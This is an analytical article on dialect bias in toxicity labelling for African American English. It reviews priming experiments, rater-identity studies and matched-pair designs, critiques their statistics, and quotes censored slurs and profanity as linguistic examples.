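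A swearword such as "bxtch" can raise both a tweet's AAE score and its chance of an "offensive" label. In the word-level checks, this overlap matters a great deal for "hateful", where one reclaimed slur accounts for most of the correlation. It seems to matter less for "abusive", where no single word accounts for most of the correlation and the very common swearword "fucking" lowers it, though a combination of words could still explain it. Self-reported race would avoid the problem, but neither labelled dataset records it.

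### Is the average tweet equally toxic in both dialects?

In a footnote, Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet isn't inherently more toxic in one dialect than in another. They add that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms about profane and toxic speech.

This is a sensible starting point. People can be kind or cruel in AAE, as in any other variety of English. Anyone who claims that its speakers are more hostile should have to provide evidence other than the disputed labels.

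But the assumption is about average tweets, which toxicity datasets don't contain. In the invented example, the search would return twice as many insults in AAE even if AAE and other English were equally hostile across Twitter as a whole. The assumption is more useful for tests on ordinary tweets, and Sap and colleagues introduced it when they ran their classifiers on collections of such tweets.

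Whether the assumption holds also depends on what "toxic" means. If any swearword makes a tweet toxic, the counts by Davidson and colleagues suggest that AAE tweets are more toxic on average, since "b\*tch" was more than three times as common in them. If a tweet is toxic only when its writer means to hurt somebody, word counts are very weak evidence of toxicity, because so many of the uses are friendly.

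For some labels, equal rates would be surprising. Davidson and colleagues expected to find more racist language in white-aligned tweets, because white people often target African Americans with racism. They had no such expectation for sexism. If they are right about racism, careful raters should label AAE tweets "hate speech" noticeably less often than other tweets. There could then be some over-labelling of AAE in the Davidson 2017 dataset despite the near-zero correlation.

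Davidson and colleagues were more cautious than Sap and colleagues on this point. They listed as a limitation that they couldn't rule out real differences between the two groups of tweets, and said that a proper test would need reliable labels for both abuse and race. Reliable labels for abuse have to come from people, so such a test would still depend on whether the raters can be trusted.

### Matched pairs

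A better test would change a post's dialect but keep its meaning. For example, some raters would see "I ain't got no problem with him" and others would see "I don't have a problem with him". If raters call the first version offensive more often, they are responding to the dialect.

In such an experiment, AAE speakers could collect real posts, some harmless and some hostile, and write a mainstream version of each. Other AAE speakers would check that the two versions match in meaning and tone and that the AAE sounds natural, since a clumsy imitation could itself annoy raters. The researchers would then split the raters at random so that nobody sees both versions of the same post, and ask everyone the same question. If 12 of 20 raters call the AAE version of a post offensive and 7 of 20 others call the mainstream version offensive, the gap for that pair is 25 percentage points. The result of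 the experiment is the average gap across all pairs.

This design rules out the other three explanations. Both versions come from the same post, so neither a keyword search nor a real difference in hostility can explain a difference in their labels. The researchers also know which dialect each version is in, so they don't need a dialect detector.

Swearwords complicate the choice of pairs. The mainstream version of "I saw his ass yesterday" is "I saw him yesterday", which removes the word that raters probably object to. A difference in their ratings could come from a dislike of swearing as easily as from unfamiliarity with AAE. The experiment needs some pairs with no swearwords in either version, to test grammar and spelling, and some like "his ass" and "him", to test vocabulary. Asking raters to restate each post in their own words would help separate those who misunderstood it from those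 who understood it and disapproved.

The test would be affordable. If the ratings were independent, about 350 for each dialect would normally be enough to detect a rise from 30% to 40% in offensive labels. The test would need more than that because each rater judges many posts and each post gets many ratings, so the ratings aren't fully independent. Sap and colleagues collected 6,755 ratings for each condition of their priming experiment, and a sample of that size would allow for a large increase over 350.

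No published study appears to have had people rate the toxicity of matched pairs in AAE and mainstream English. Several have come close.

*Dialect on Trial* applied the design to speech. A 32-year-old African American professor from California recorded a two-minute account of his weekend, written to resemble an alibi, once in AAE and once in mainstream English. The researchers randomly assigned 116 undergraduates to hear one version. Those who heard AAE were more likely to think that the speaker was Black and less educated. Dialect therefore affected how listeners judged the speaker, but the study did not ask them whether his words were offensive.

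Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, paired AAE tweets with mainstream versions that had the same intent. Sentiment classifiers labelled the AAE versions negative more often. The study also used human judges, but they rated the quality of text that the language model GPT-2 generated to follow the tweets.

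The closest match to the ideal experiment used language models in place of people. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both dialects and had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about them. Eighteen models called the AAE versions toxic more often, by an average of about 9 percentage points, and all 19 judged them angry more often, by about 15 points. The AAE features Törnberg lists involve grammar and pronunciation, such as habitual "be" and "gon'" for the future, so swearing is unlikely to explain the gap. But 20 constructed messages are a small sample, and language models can't substitute for the crowd workers who labelled tweets in 2017.

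Researchers used to have a good excuse for not running the experiment on people, because paired text was scarce. Rios argued in *FuzzE* that measuring this kind of bias in classifiers requires text in both dialects, which is hard to collect quickly. Much more paired text is now available. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* reports 2,019 pairs in the set by Groenwold and colleagues, and 346 in a 2023 set for which AAE speakers wrote the counterparts. It adds 17,479 pairs, all based on real tweets of at least ten words.

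A language model wrote the mainstream versions in this new set, so some of them may have changed the tone of the original. Three native AAE speakers checked whether the meaning was preserved in 2,000 examples, and all three gave the same answer in 91.3% of cases. The set also includes a translation of each mainstream version back into AAE by the same model, which human raters could judge in an experiment. If raters labelled this third version like the original tweet but labelled the mainstream version as less offensive, the dialect would be a more likely cause of the difference than a change of tone in translation.

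## Telling raters the dialect or the author's likely race

In 2019 Sap and colleagues kept the tweets the same and varied what they told raters about the dialect or the author's likely race, whereas a matched-pair test would vary a post's dialect and keep its meaning constant. If raters call AAE tweets offensive because they don't recognise the dialect, they should do so less often when told what it is.

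Raters who were told the dialect or the author's likely race labelled roughly ten percentage points fewer of the tweets in African American English as offensive. The reason is less clear, because these raters also got advice on how to answer.

### What each group saw

Sap and colleagues sampled 1,351 tweets across dialects and toxicity labels from the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets. They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and used different raters for each of three conditions. They collected five ratings of every tweet in each condition.

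| Condition | Raters | Share white | What the screen said about the tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 76% | A Twitter user tweeted it |
| Dialect priming | 143 | 77% | A Twitter user tweeted it, and "our AI system thinks" it is in African American English |
| Race priming | 81 | 72% | A Twitter user "that is likely Black/African American" tweeted it |

The "AI system" was the dialect detector by Blodgett and colleagues. The guesses about race also came from this detector, so a tweet it classed as AAE was labelled as having a likely Black author. Primed raters could tick a box if they thought the prediction was wrong.

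All the raters then answered the same two questions, about whether the tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone.

The primed groups also read extra instructions. The dialect-priming group read that dialects of English are strongly associated with race and ethnicity, and received links to Wikipedia pages about the dialects. Both groups read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The examples were "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass", which the instructions described as harmless in AAE or when Black people say them.

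The race-priming instructions also contained a table of solved examples, with the author's race beside each answer. Two examples had Black authors. One described a heavy loss at basketball ("got my black ass handed to me"), and the other complained about a "n\*gga" who kept phoning during a shift. Both were marked "not toxic". "You are a MORON", by a white author, was marked "toxic". Oddly, so was a Latino author's complaint about "dem stupid traffic lights".

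### The answers for AAE tweets

| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| Offensive to anyone | Dialect priming | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to anyone | Race priming | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| Offensive to you | Dialect priming | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
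| Offensive to you | Race priming | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

The mean counts each "yes" as 1, each "maybe" as 0.5 and each "no" as 0. For "offensive to anyone", this gives

- control: 0.425 + 0.5 × 0.251 = 0.55
- dialect priming: 0.331 + 0.5 × 0.227 = 0.44
- race priming: 0.301 + 0.5 × 0.284 = 0.44

Both drops from 0.55 to 0.44 were statistically significant, with p far below 0.001. For "offensive to you", only race priming had a significant effect; dialect priming moved the mean from 0.33 to 0.30. So learning the dialect mainly changed raters' judgements of how other people might react, and had little effect on their own reactions.

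The two kinds of priming have the same mean for "offensive to anyone", but race priming reduced "yes" answers more, while dialect priming moved more raters to "no" and left fewer at "maybe". If a team counts "maybe" as offensive, the share of offensive ratings is 67.6% for the control group, 55.8% for dialect priming and 58.5% for race priming, so dialect priming looks more effective. Race priming looks more effective if the team counts only "yes".

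### How solid the differences are

The 6,755 ratings in each condition came from far fewer people. On average, a rater gave 61 ratings in the control group, 47 under dialect priming and 83 under race priming. Raters could do as many tasks as they liked, so a few may have given a large share of the ratings. A strict rater tends to be strict across tweets, so 80 ratings from one person carry less information than one rating each from 80 people.

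Sap and colleagues don't say how many of the tweets were in AAE or whether their statistical test accounted for repeated ratings by the same person. For a rough check, assume that a third of the tweets were in AAE, that raters shared the work evenly, and that a fifth of the variation in ratings came from some raters being stricter than others. The effect of dialect priming on "offensive to anyone" would then be nearly four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), which is unlikely to happen by chance. The effect of race priming on "offensive to you" would be about 2.6 times its standard error, which is weaker evidence. The evidence for both effects would be weaker if a few raters did much of the work.

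The check assumes that the groups were alike to begin with. Sap and colleagues call the experiment controlled but don't say that they assigned raters to conditions at random. The groups had a similar racial mix, but they could have differed in other relevant ways, such as politics, which Sap and colleagues later linked to ratings of AAE in *Annotators with Attitudes*.

More importantly, the published results cover only the AAE tweets. If priming also lowered the ratings of tweets in white-aligned English by ten points, it made raters more lenient in general without reducing the difference between dialects. Without the ratings for white-aligned tweets, readers also can't tell how much of that difference remained after priming.

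### Information about the tweet, or the answer to the question

Sap and colleagues illustrated the screens with the tweet "I swear I saw his ass yesterday". A primed rater first reads that "-ass" is harmless in AAE, and then that this tweet is in AAE. The rater can answer "no" by combining the two statements, without knowing the dialect.

This makes it hard to tell what caused the drop. The note about harmless words might have caused it without the label, because a rater who learns that "-ass" can be harmless may apply this to every post. It is also possible that the label had no effect without the note, since a rater who doesn't know how speakers of African American English use "ass" would learn little from the label.

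Raters were also under some pressure to follow the advice, because the instructions warned that they might get less work in future if their answers were "very different from what we're looking for". Even if every group saw this warning, only the primed raters had also read which words to treat as harmless.

This matters little to a team that only wants better labels. The team can give raters the dialect, the note and the examples together, since that combination changed the answers. The note is also sound advice, since linguists such as Spears had reached the same view of these words. But the experiment doesn't show why raters gave the original labels. Its results fit equally well whether raters didn't recognise AAE or recognised it, disliked the words anyway, and changed their answers to follow the instructions.

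Some control raters probably guessed the author's race without being told. In *Written standard sentence materials convey social information*, 130 people read ordinary sentences and said whether they would be fairly certain of the writer's race or ethnicity. For sentences from Reddit, 18.2% of the answers were "yes". People differed a lot, and 21 of them answered "no" to all 160 sentences they read. A tweet with habitual "be" and "n\*gga" gives a reader much more evidence of the writer's race than most Reddit sentences do. For raters who would have assumed that the author was Black even without the label, the label added no information, so any effect on them must have come mostly from the instructions.

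Sap and colleagues' data could help separate the effect of the label from that of the note. The note named only two expressions, so the AAE tweets that contain neither are a fairer test of the label. A similar drop for those tweets would be hard to attribute to the note, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

### Raters who don't want to seem prejudiced

About three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have avoided calling a Black person's tweet offensive because it would look bad. Sap and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, citing research that people who want to appear unprejudiced can hold back stereotypes.

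Only race priming, which put the author's race beside each tweet, changed raters' answers to the more personal question of whether a tweet was "offensive to you". We would expect this if raters were protecting their image.

Answers to the "offensive to anyone" question changed by about as much under dialect priming as under race priming. Raters' concern for their own image can't easily explain the change, because the question is about how other people would react, and a "yes" reveals little about the rater. The raters were also anonymous, and were told they wouldn't be asked for their names.

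This motive also doesn't necessarily make a label worse. A rater who hesitates before marking "his ass" as offensive may be correcting a hasty judgement, although the second judgement is better only if the tweet was harmless.

### Fewer offensive labels or better ones

The experiment had no correct labels to check the ratings against. Sap and colleagues treated the drop in "offensive" ratings as a reduction in bias, which is right only if the control raters had chosen "offensive" too often.

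Suppose that 30 out of 100 AAE tweets are abusive. The control raters mark 42 tweets offensive, 27 of them abusive and 15 harmless. Primed raters mark 33. Here are two ways to reach that number:

| | Abusive tweets marked offensive | Harmless tweets marked offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 27 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 42 |
| Priming works | 27 of 30 | 6 of 70 | 33 |
| Priming backfires | 18 of 30 | 15 of 70 | 33 |

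The published percentages are compatible with priming either helping or backfiring. Primed raters might stop labelling nine harmless tweets as toxic without missing any more abusive ones, or they might miss nine more abusive tweets and still label the same harmless ones as toxic.

If this approach backfired, it would also hurt AAE speakers, because they are among the people who receive abuse written in AAE. The instructions increase this risk by describing words as harmless. A rater who takes this literally could fail to flag a tweet that tells a woman to get her ugly ass off Twitter.

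The primed raters did not excuse every AAE tweet. They still answered "yes" to "offensive to anyone" for about a third of the AAE tweets and "maybe" for about another quarter. Checking whether they chose the right tweets would require judgements from people who understand them.

### Later experiments on who the author is

No published study appears to have repeated the 2019 experiment with new raters. Later studies of reclaimed slurs and openly hostile posts help answer some of the open questions.

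For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer raters shared the labelling. They judged each post first as if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and then as if the author were an outsider. They labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed a group member wrote them, and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider did.

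Much of that gap came from the definition of "harmful" that raters had to follow. Nine of its eleven criteria, including using a slur as an insult and attacking a minority, applied only to people outside the group. The other two, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to everyone. The 2019 instructions have the same weakness in a milder form.

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked six Black raters whether a moderation model should report each of 100 posts containing the n-word as hate speech, first supposing that the author was Black and then that the author was not. The raters generally wanted fewer posts reported if the author was Black. This is better evidence than the priming experiment that the author's identity matters in itself, because nobody had told these raters which words were harmless.

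Chance and colleagues also compared the raters' answers with scores from Perspective, a text-only classifier. The average difference between its "identity attack" score and the share of raters who would report a post was 0.14 when raters supposed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they supposed the author was Black. Perspective in effect scored the posts as if outsiders had written them. None scored below 0.40, and the score for "N\*gga be drunk just like me and my n\*ggas" was 0.74 higher than the share of raters who would report it if the author were Black.

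The study's design and sample are good reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The raters imagined the authors, and because they answered both versions for every post, they could easily see what the researchers were comparing. Chance and colleagues recruited through organisations such as Black in AI, whose members are not typical social media users, and they don't claim that the results generalise.

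The six raters also agreed very little. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and found 0.17 for posts by a supposed Black author and −0.06 for posts by a supposed outsider. Alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer, which may partly explain the figure for outsiders. Asking a few Black raters would therefore not have given the 2019 experiment a clear set of correct labels.

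Dorn and colleagues' raters agreed with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.80 for posts by group members. The study's detailed definition probably helped. Strict rules make raters more consistent, but the labels then reflect the rules as much as the raters' own reading of the posts.

The evidence is fairly reassuring that raters who know the author's group will not excuse abuse. When Chance and colleagues' raters considered a post derogatory, the author's group made little difference to whether they would report it, although the sample was too small for statistically significant results. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, found something similar in a much larger randomised experiment. They showed 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented posts each, varying both the message and the sender's apparent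 identity. The type and severity of the message influenced the ratings most. The sender's identity mattered less, though people tended to favour their own political side.

The messages in that experiment were blunt. "Muslims should be deported", for example, means much the same whoever posts it, whereas the meaning of "Wussup, n\*gga" depends on who posts it. The most likely explanation for the two studies' results is that people use the author's identity to interpret ambiguous words and mostly ignore it when the hostility is obvious. Neither study tested raters who had first read that an author's words were harmless, so neither rules out that the 2019 instructions led raters to miss abuse.

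### When the label shown to raters is wrong

Primed raters saw the detector's prediction, which is unreliable for single tweets and even less reliable for the author's race. The errors are most dangerous with "n\*gga", because the detector associates the word with AAE whoever writes it. When a white user aims it at a Black user, raters may well see a label saying that the author is likely Black, along with instructions that describe the word as harmless. When the detector misses an AAE tweet, raters see it labelled as "General American English", which could make them harsher than if they had seen no label.

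Raters could read the tweet and tick a box if the prediction seemed wrong, which was a sensible precaution. But spotting a wrong dialect label requires some knowledge of the dialect, and priming is meant to help raters who lack it. Sap and colleagues don't report how often raters ticked the box. AAE speakers could check the labels before the raters see them, though a team that can afford this might prefer to have those speakers judge the toxicity themselves.

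Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities, even to improve hate speech detection, because they think it supports surveillance. Dialect priming is easier to defend against this objection than race priming because it describes the text rather than the author.

### The classifier that nobody trained

Priming is useful for moderation only if it improves the classifier trained on the labels. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the primed ratings, and their 1,351 tweets would have made a small training set compared with the original datasets. They published average ratings, and the effect of priming could be smaller or larger once a majority vote turns individual ratings into final labels.

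A classifier might benefit, because the detector based its guesses only on the words of the tweet, and the classifier reads those same words. It could learn to treat "ass" differently when it appears among other signs of AAE. It couldn't learn this if raters had relied on the author's profile. A Black user and a white user might then get opposite labels for identical sentences, but a classifier that sees only the text has to give both the same score.

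Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, provide indirect support for priming raters. They changed some of the toxic labels in the Founta 2018 dataset to take dialect into account, and the classifier they trained on the relabelled data was less biased against AAE. Their new labels came from an automatic method, however, and no one has tested whether labels from primed raters would also reduce a classifier's bias.

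### Showing raters the conversation

A rater who can't tell whether "his ass" is friendly might find out from the message being replied to. But Zhou and colleagues note that raters of the Founta 2018 dataset saw neither the conversation nor the author's profile.

Studies of other online comments suggest that seeing the conversation seldom changes how raters judge a comment, and that when it does, the comment often seems less toxic. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), some raters saw a comment with the one it answered and others saw it alone. The share who called it toxic was usually the same in both groups. Where the shares differed, the raters without context mostly saw more toxicity. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021), raters labelled a comment, read the conversation and labelled it again. When they changed a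 label, it was mainly from toxic to non-toxic, because the surrounding messages tended to be friendly or neutral.

*Toxicity Detection* (2020) offers only weak evidence of the opposite effect. It used 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and two groups of raters. Context changed the result for 13 comments, making nine look more toxic and four less. Tossing a coin 13 times gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

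None of these experiments compared dialects, so the benefit for AAE is a guess. The guess is reasonable because a friendly reply is evidence about the tweet being rated, whereas a dialect label only describes how speakers often use a word. Showing the conversation also avoids guessing anyone's race or telling raters the answer.

The classifier would need the conversation too, or it would again be learning from labels that depend on information missing from its input. Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of adding context in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, using Spanish-language replies to news organisations on Twitter. Adding the news post to the classifier's input raised its macro F1, a score that penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, by 4.2 points when it sorted replies into hateful and not hateful. The gain was 5.5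 points when it also had to identify details such as which group a reply attacked.

### A cleaner priming experiment

The main fix is to test the dialect label separately from the note about harmless words, which takes four groups of raters. The percentages below are invented and show what share of harmless AAE posts each group might mark as offensive.

| | No note about harmless words | Note about harmless words |
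|---|---|---|
| No dialect label | 43% | 36% |
| Dialect label | 40% | 32% |

With these figures, the label lowers the rate by 3 or 4 points and the note lowers it by 7 or 8, so most of the drop from 43% to 32% comes from the note. The 2019 experiment compared only the conditions equivalent to those with rates of 43% and 32% here, so it could not separate the effect of the label from that of the note.

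A computer should assign raters to the groups at random. All four groups should get equally long instructions and the same pay, and none should get a warning about giving the answers that the researchers want. The study should either drop the solved examples or make them a separate condition.

The posts should include harmless and hostile AAE, and the same mix in white-aligned English. Only some of the harmless AAE posts should contain the words in the note, to show whether raters also apply the advice to posts without them. AAE speakers would confirm the dialect of every post in advance and say whether it is hostile. Since they won't always agree, the researchers should keep the share who found each post hostile rather than force a single answer. They can then report how many harmless posts each group of raters marked offensive and how many hostile posts it missed.

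Testing the effect of the author's race is harder, because the researchers shouldn't lie to raters about real people. They could ask raters to suppose that the author is Black or white, as Chance and colleagues did with group members and outsiders, but give each rater only one version of any post. A rater might suppose a Black author for one post and a white author for the next, while other raters get the reverse, which makes the comparison less obvious. A questionnaire at the end could measure how much each rater cares about appearing unprejudiced. If priming changed the ratings only of people who care a great deal, the likely reason would be concern for their image.

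As with matched pairs, the result would be the average gap between the two versions of each post. Törnberg's test of whether such an average differed from zero would also work here. Comparing each post with itself cancels out the wide variation in how offensive posts are. With human raters, the analysis would also have to allow for some being stricter than others.

The experiment needn't be large. If each rater judged 20 harmless AAE posts among the others, and differences in strictness between raters accounted for a fifth of the variation, about 280 raters would normally be enough to detect an 8-point effect of the label. Sap and colleagues recruited more than that, 334. Detecting a 4-point effect would take about 1,100 raters. Researchers could then have raters label several thousand new tweets using the instructions that worked best, which would be enough to train a classifier and test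 whether it flags fewer harmless AAE posts without missing more abuse.

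## Choosing the raters

Instead of priming raters with knowledge they may lack, a team could recruit people who already understand the posts, most obviously by recruiting more Black raters. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues tested whether raters' race, politics and beliefs predict how toxic they find AAE. Black and white raters gave AAE posts similar ratings. Conservative raters rated them as somewhat more toxic, but the differences were small.

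### 641 raters and 15 posts

The first of the paper's two studies had many people rate a few posts. In spring 2021 the team recruited 641 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk. Of these, 85% were white and 13% Black; 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Workers on the site tend to be white and liberal, so the team first ran a short survey to find enough Black and conservative people.

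Every rater saw the same 15 posts, of which five had anti-Black content, five had swearwords and five were in AAE. No post belonged to two groups, so the AAE posts had no swearing. The team chose the AAE posts from 26 high-scoring tweets in the Founta 2018 dataset, keeping only those on which three student assistants agreed about vulgarity and offence to minorities. Raters said how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. The team averaged the first two answers into an offensiveness score.

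The raters then answered questions about their beliefs on five-point scales. Three of these scales matter most for AAE:

- **Racist beliefs.** Raters said how far they agreed with five statements from the Modern Racism Scale, such as "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States". The scale measures denial of inequality and resentment of minorities.
- **Traditionalism.** Raters said how important obedience, self-restraint, respect for elders and customs were in their lives.
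- **Language purism.** Raters judged four statements that the team wrote, including "There exists such a thing as good proper English".

Conservatism correlated with scores on the scales for racist beliefs (0.70), traditionalism (0.53) and language purism (0.26). The team tested each characteristic separately, so the results can't show which one is responsible for an effect.

Sap and colleagues expected white raters, conservatives and people who scored high on any of the three scales to rate AAE as more offensive and more racist. None of the five predictions held for offensiveness. Black and white raters differed by 0.14 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with p above 0.1. In the ratings of how racist the AAE was, raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with their ratings, which explains less than 1% of the variation. Conservatism had a correlation of 0.08 and narrowly missed statistical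 significance.

Testing five predictions on each of two ratings makes ten tests, and only one passed. If the tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one would still pass about 40% of the time.

The result for race rules out a large difference in how Black and white raters see AAE, but not a modest one. The study had only about 83 Black raters, so the figure of 0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.23 either way.

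The five AAE posts also gave raters little to disagree about. "Ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" is easy to follow for someone who doesn't speak AAE, and none of the five contained "his ass" or "n\*gga". Raters found the AAE posts the least offensive of the three groups. Ratings of the swearing posts depended more on the rater, with offensiveness correlating at 0.25 with traditionalism, 0.17 with conservatism and 0.11 with language purism. Traditional raters could therefore penalise AAE in a real dataset because keyword searches collect AAE tweets that contain swearwords.

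### 173 raters and 571 posts

The second study was closer to an ordinary labelling job. It had 173 raters and 571 posts, including 270 that the dialect detector had classed as AAE. These could contain swearwords and reclaimed slurs. Two white liberals, two white conservatives and two Black raters judged each post, so a gap between the groups can't come from one group getting ruder posts. The team reduced each belief scale to a single statement to save time.

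The table gives the results for AAE posts in both studies. "Borderline" means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.075, and a dash means the association was not significant.

| Rater characteristic | Study 1: offensive | Study 1: racist | Study 2: offensive | Study 2: racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | – | r = 0.08 (borderline) | β = 0.14 | β = 0.21 |
| Racist beliefs | – | r = 0.09 | β = 0.13 (borderline) | – |
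| Traditionalism | – | – | β = 0.14 | β = 0.11 (borderline) |
| Language purism | – | – | – | – |
| Race (Black or white) | – | – | – | – |

The coefficient β estimates how much a rating rises when the characteristic rises by one unit, after allowing for raters who are strict about everything. For politics, 0 is liberal and 1 is conservative. The paper doesn't say whether the team rescaled the ratings first. If the team didn't, conservatives rated AAE posts on average about a seventh of a point more offensive than liberals did, on a five-point scale. Conservatives made up 30% of the raters, so replacing them all with liberals would have lowered the average rating by only about 0.04 points.

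Conservative raters scored posts containing "n\*gga" as more racist, with a β of 0.47 (p = 0.003), more than twice the figure for all AAE posts. They may have misunderstood the word, or they may have known that the writer was being friendly but called the post racist because they think nobody should ever use the word.

### How well the data support the paper's summary

*Annotators with Attitudes* reports that raters' identities and beliefs were strongly associated with their ratings, and that conservatives and people with high scores for racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic.

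The results for anti-Black posts can fairly be called "strong". In the first study, raters' racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with calling those posts racist, which accounted for about a third of the variation. The results for AAE were all much weaker.

The claim about conservatives has reasonable support, because the effect was significant for both ratings in the second study and in the same direction for racism in the first. The claim about racist beliefs has much weaker support. In the first study, these beliefs predicted calling AAE posts racist but not offensive. In the second, they did not predict calling the posts racist, and their link with calling them offensive was only borderline.

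In the first study, raters found the AAE posts slightly more racist than the swearing posts (d = 0.19), even though the AAE posts were about things like Jordans and flowers. When the team split the raters by race and politics, this gap was significant among white people and liberals, but not among Black people or conservatives. White and liberal raters were also the largest groups, so a gap of the same size was easier to detect among them. Even so, conservatives clearly aren't the only ones who mistake AAE for racist speech.

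Excluding conservative raters would therefore do little to make labels for AAE fairer. Screening raters for racist beliefs makes more sense when the posts attack Black people, because raters with those beliefs tend to miss such attacks.

### Race and knowledge of the dialect

Neither study asked raters whether they spoke AAE, had grown up around it or could explain what the posts meant. Race is a poor proxy for any of these. Many Black Americans don't speak AAE, and Sap and colleagues point out that attitudes to it vary among Black people. They also note that people who aren't Black increasingly use it on social media. A white rater from a mostly Black neighbourhood may understand "his ass" better than a Black rater who grew up somewhere else.

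An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose that raters who know AAE call 20% of harmless AAE posts offensive and raters who don't know it call 40% offensive. If 80% of the Black raters and 40% of the white raters know the dialect, then

- Black raters: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%
- white raters: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%

Familiarity makes a difference of 20 percentage points here, but the difference by race is only 8 points. The second study had about 35 Black raters, so it could easily miss a gap of that size.

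Researchers sometimes write as if familiarity with AAE had an established effect on ratings. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites the 2019 priming paper for the claim that raters unfamiliar with AAE are more likely to label it racist, but that paper's experiment didn't measure familiarity with the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* did compare AAE speakers with non-speakers, but it had only three speakers and its questions were about emotions.

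### Whose ratings Perspective matched

In October 2021 Sap and colleagues ran the 571 posts through Perspective and correlated its toxicity scores with the ratings of different groups. They split the raters at the average score on each belief scale. For AAE posts, Perspective's scores matched some groups' racism ratings better than others':

- women's better than men's, by 0.22 in r
- language purists' better than other raters', by 0.14
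- traditionalists' better than other raters', by 0.10
- white raters' better than Black raters', by 0.08

The last difference was not significant (p = 0.07), yet the paper concludes that Perspective aligns more with white raters' view of AAE. The design may have produced some of this gap, because each post had up to four white raters but only two Black ones. If the team averaged the ratings for each post before correlating them, which the paper doesn't specify, the white average would be less noisy and would correlate more strongly with most other measures.

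The results for purists and traditionalists are firmer, but they come from a table of 80 comparisons. Thirteen passed the 0.05 threshold, when about four would be expected to pass by chance. Sap and colleagues call the work a pilot study, which seems right.

A correlation reflects the order and relative spacing of the posts' scores, not their level. Perspective's scores for AAE posts could all be far too high by Black raters' standards and still correlate perfectly with those raters' scores.

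### Raters from the group under discussion

Rater identity matters more clearly for posts about a group than for posts written in its dialect. A Black rater may recognise a veiled insult against Black people from having heard it before, which is a different skill from understanding dialect words such as "BIN".

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues had three pools of US raters label the same 25,500 news comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. A third of the comments were sampled for mentions of African Americans, a third for mentions of LGBTQ people, and a third for mentioning neither. Each comment was rated by five people from each pool.

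The African American and control pools did not differ significantly in how toxic they found the comments, but they did on narrower questions. The table shows the control pool's odds of applying each label, divided by the African American pool's odds.

| Label | Odds ratio, control to African American pool |
|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.94 |
| Insult | 1.07 |
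| Profanity | 0.95 |
| Threat | 0.71 |

Only the ratio for threats is far from 1. Each pool gave 127,500 ratings, so even tiny differences reached significance.

Some disagreements between the two pools cancel out in the averages. One comment mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white, then added "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called it toxic and none of the control raters did. For another comment, which mocked the idea that a man was "not brown enough" to be labelled a terrorist, the ratings were reversed. The team picked these extreme cases from the hundred largest disagreements, but they are still a good reason not to treat two pools as interchangeable just because their averages match.

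The average toxicity ratings of the two pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale for 12.4% of comments. Some of that is ordinary disagreement, since two groups of five people from the same pool would also differ sometimes. A second set of control raters would have shown how much. Among the comments with such a gap, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of those with no gap. By design, two-thirds of the sampled comments mentioned an identity, so 71% is only slightly more than expected. Goyal and colleagues nevertheless take the difference as a reason to use specialised pools for comments that mention an identity.

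Goyal and colleagues chose the description "African American" over "Black" because they thought it was more likely to include AAE speakers. They didn't test the raters' dialect or select comments for AAE. Raters also had to match the researchers' answers on at least 75% of the questions in a screening test, which may have made the pools more alike. To limit this, the team left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the test.

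Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found a clearer difference between raters inside and outside the group a post was about. They recruited 828 people to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Black people. Three raters from the group in question and three from outside it judged how toxic each post would be to that group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

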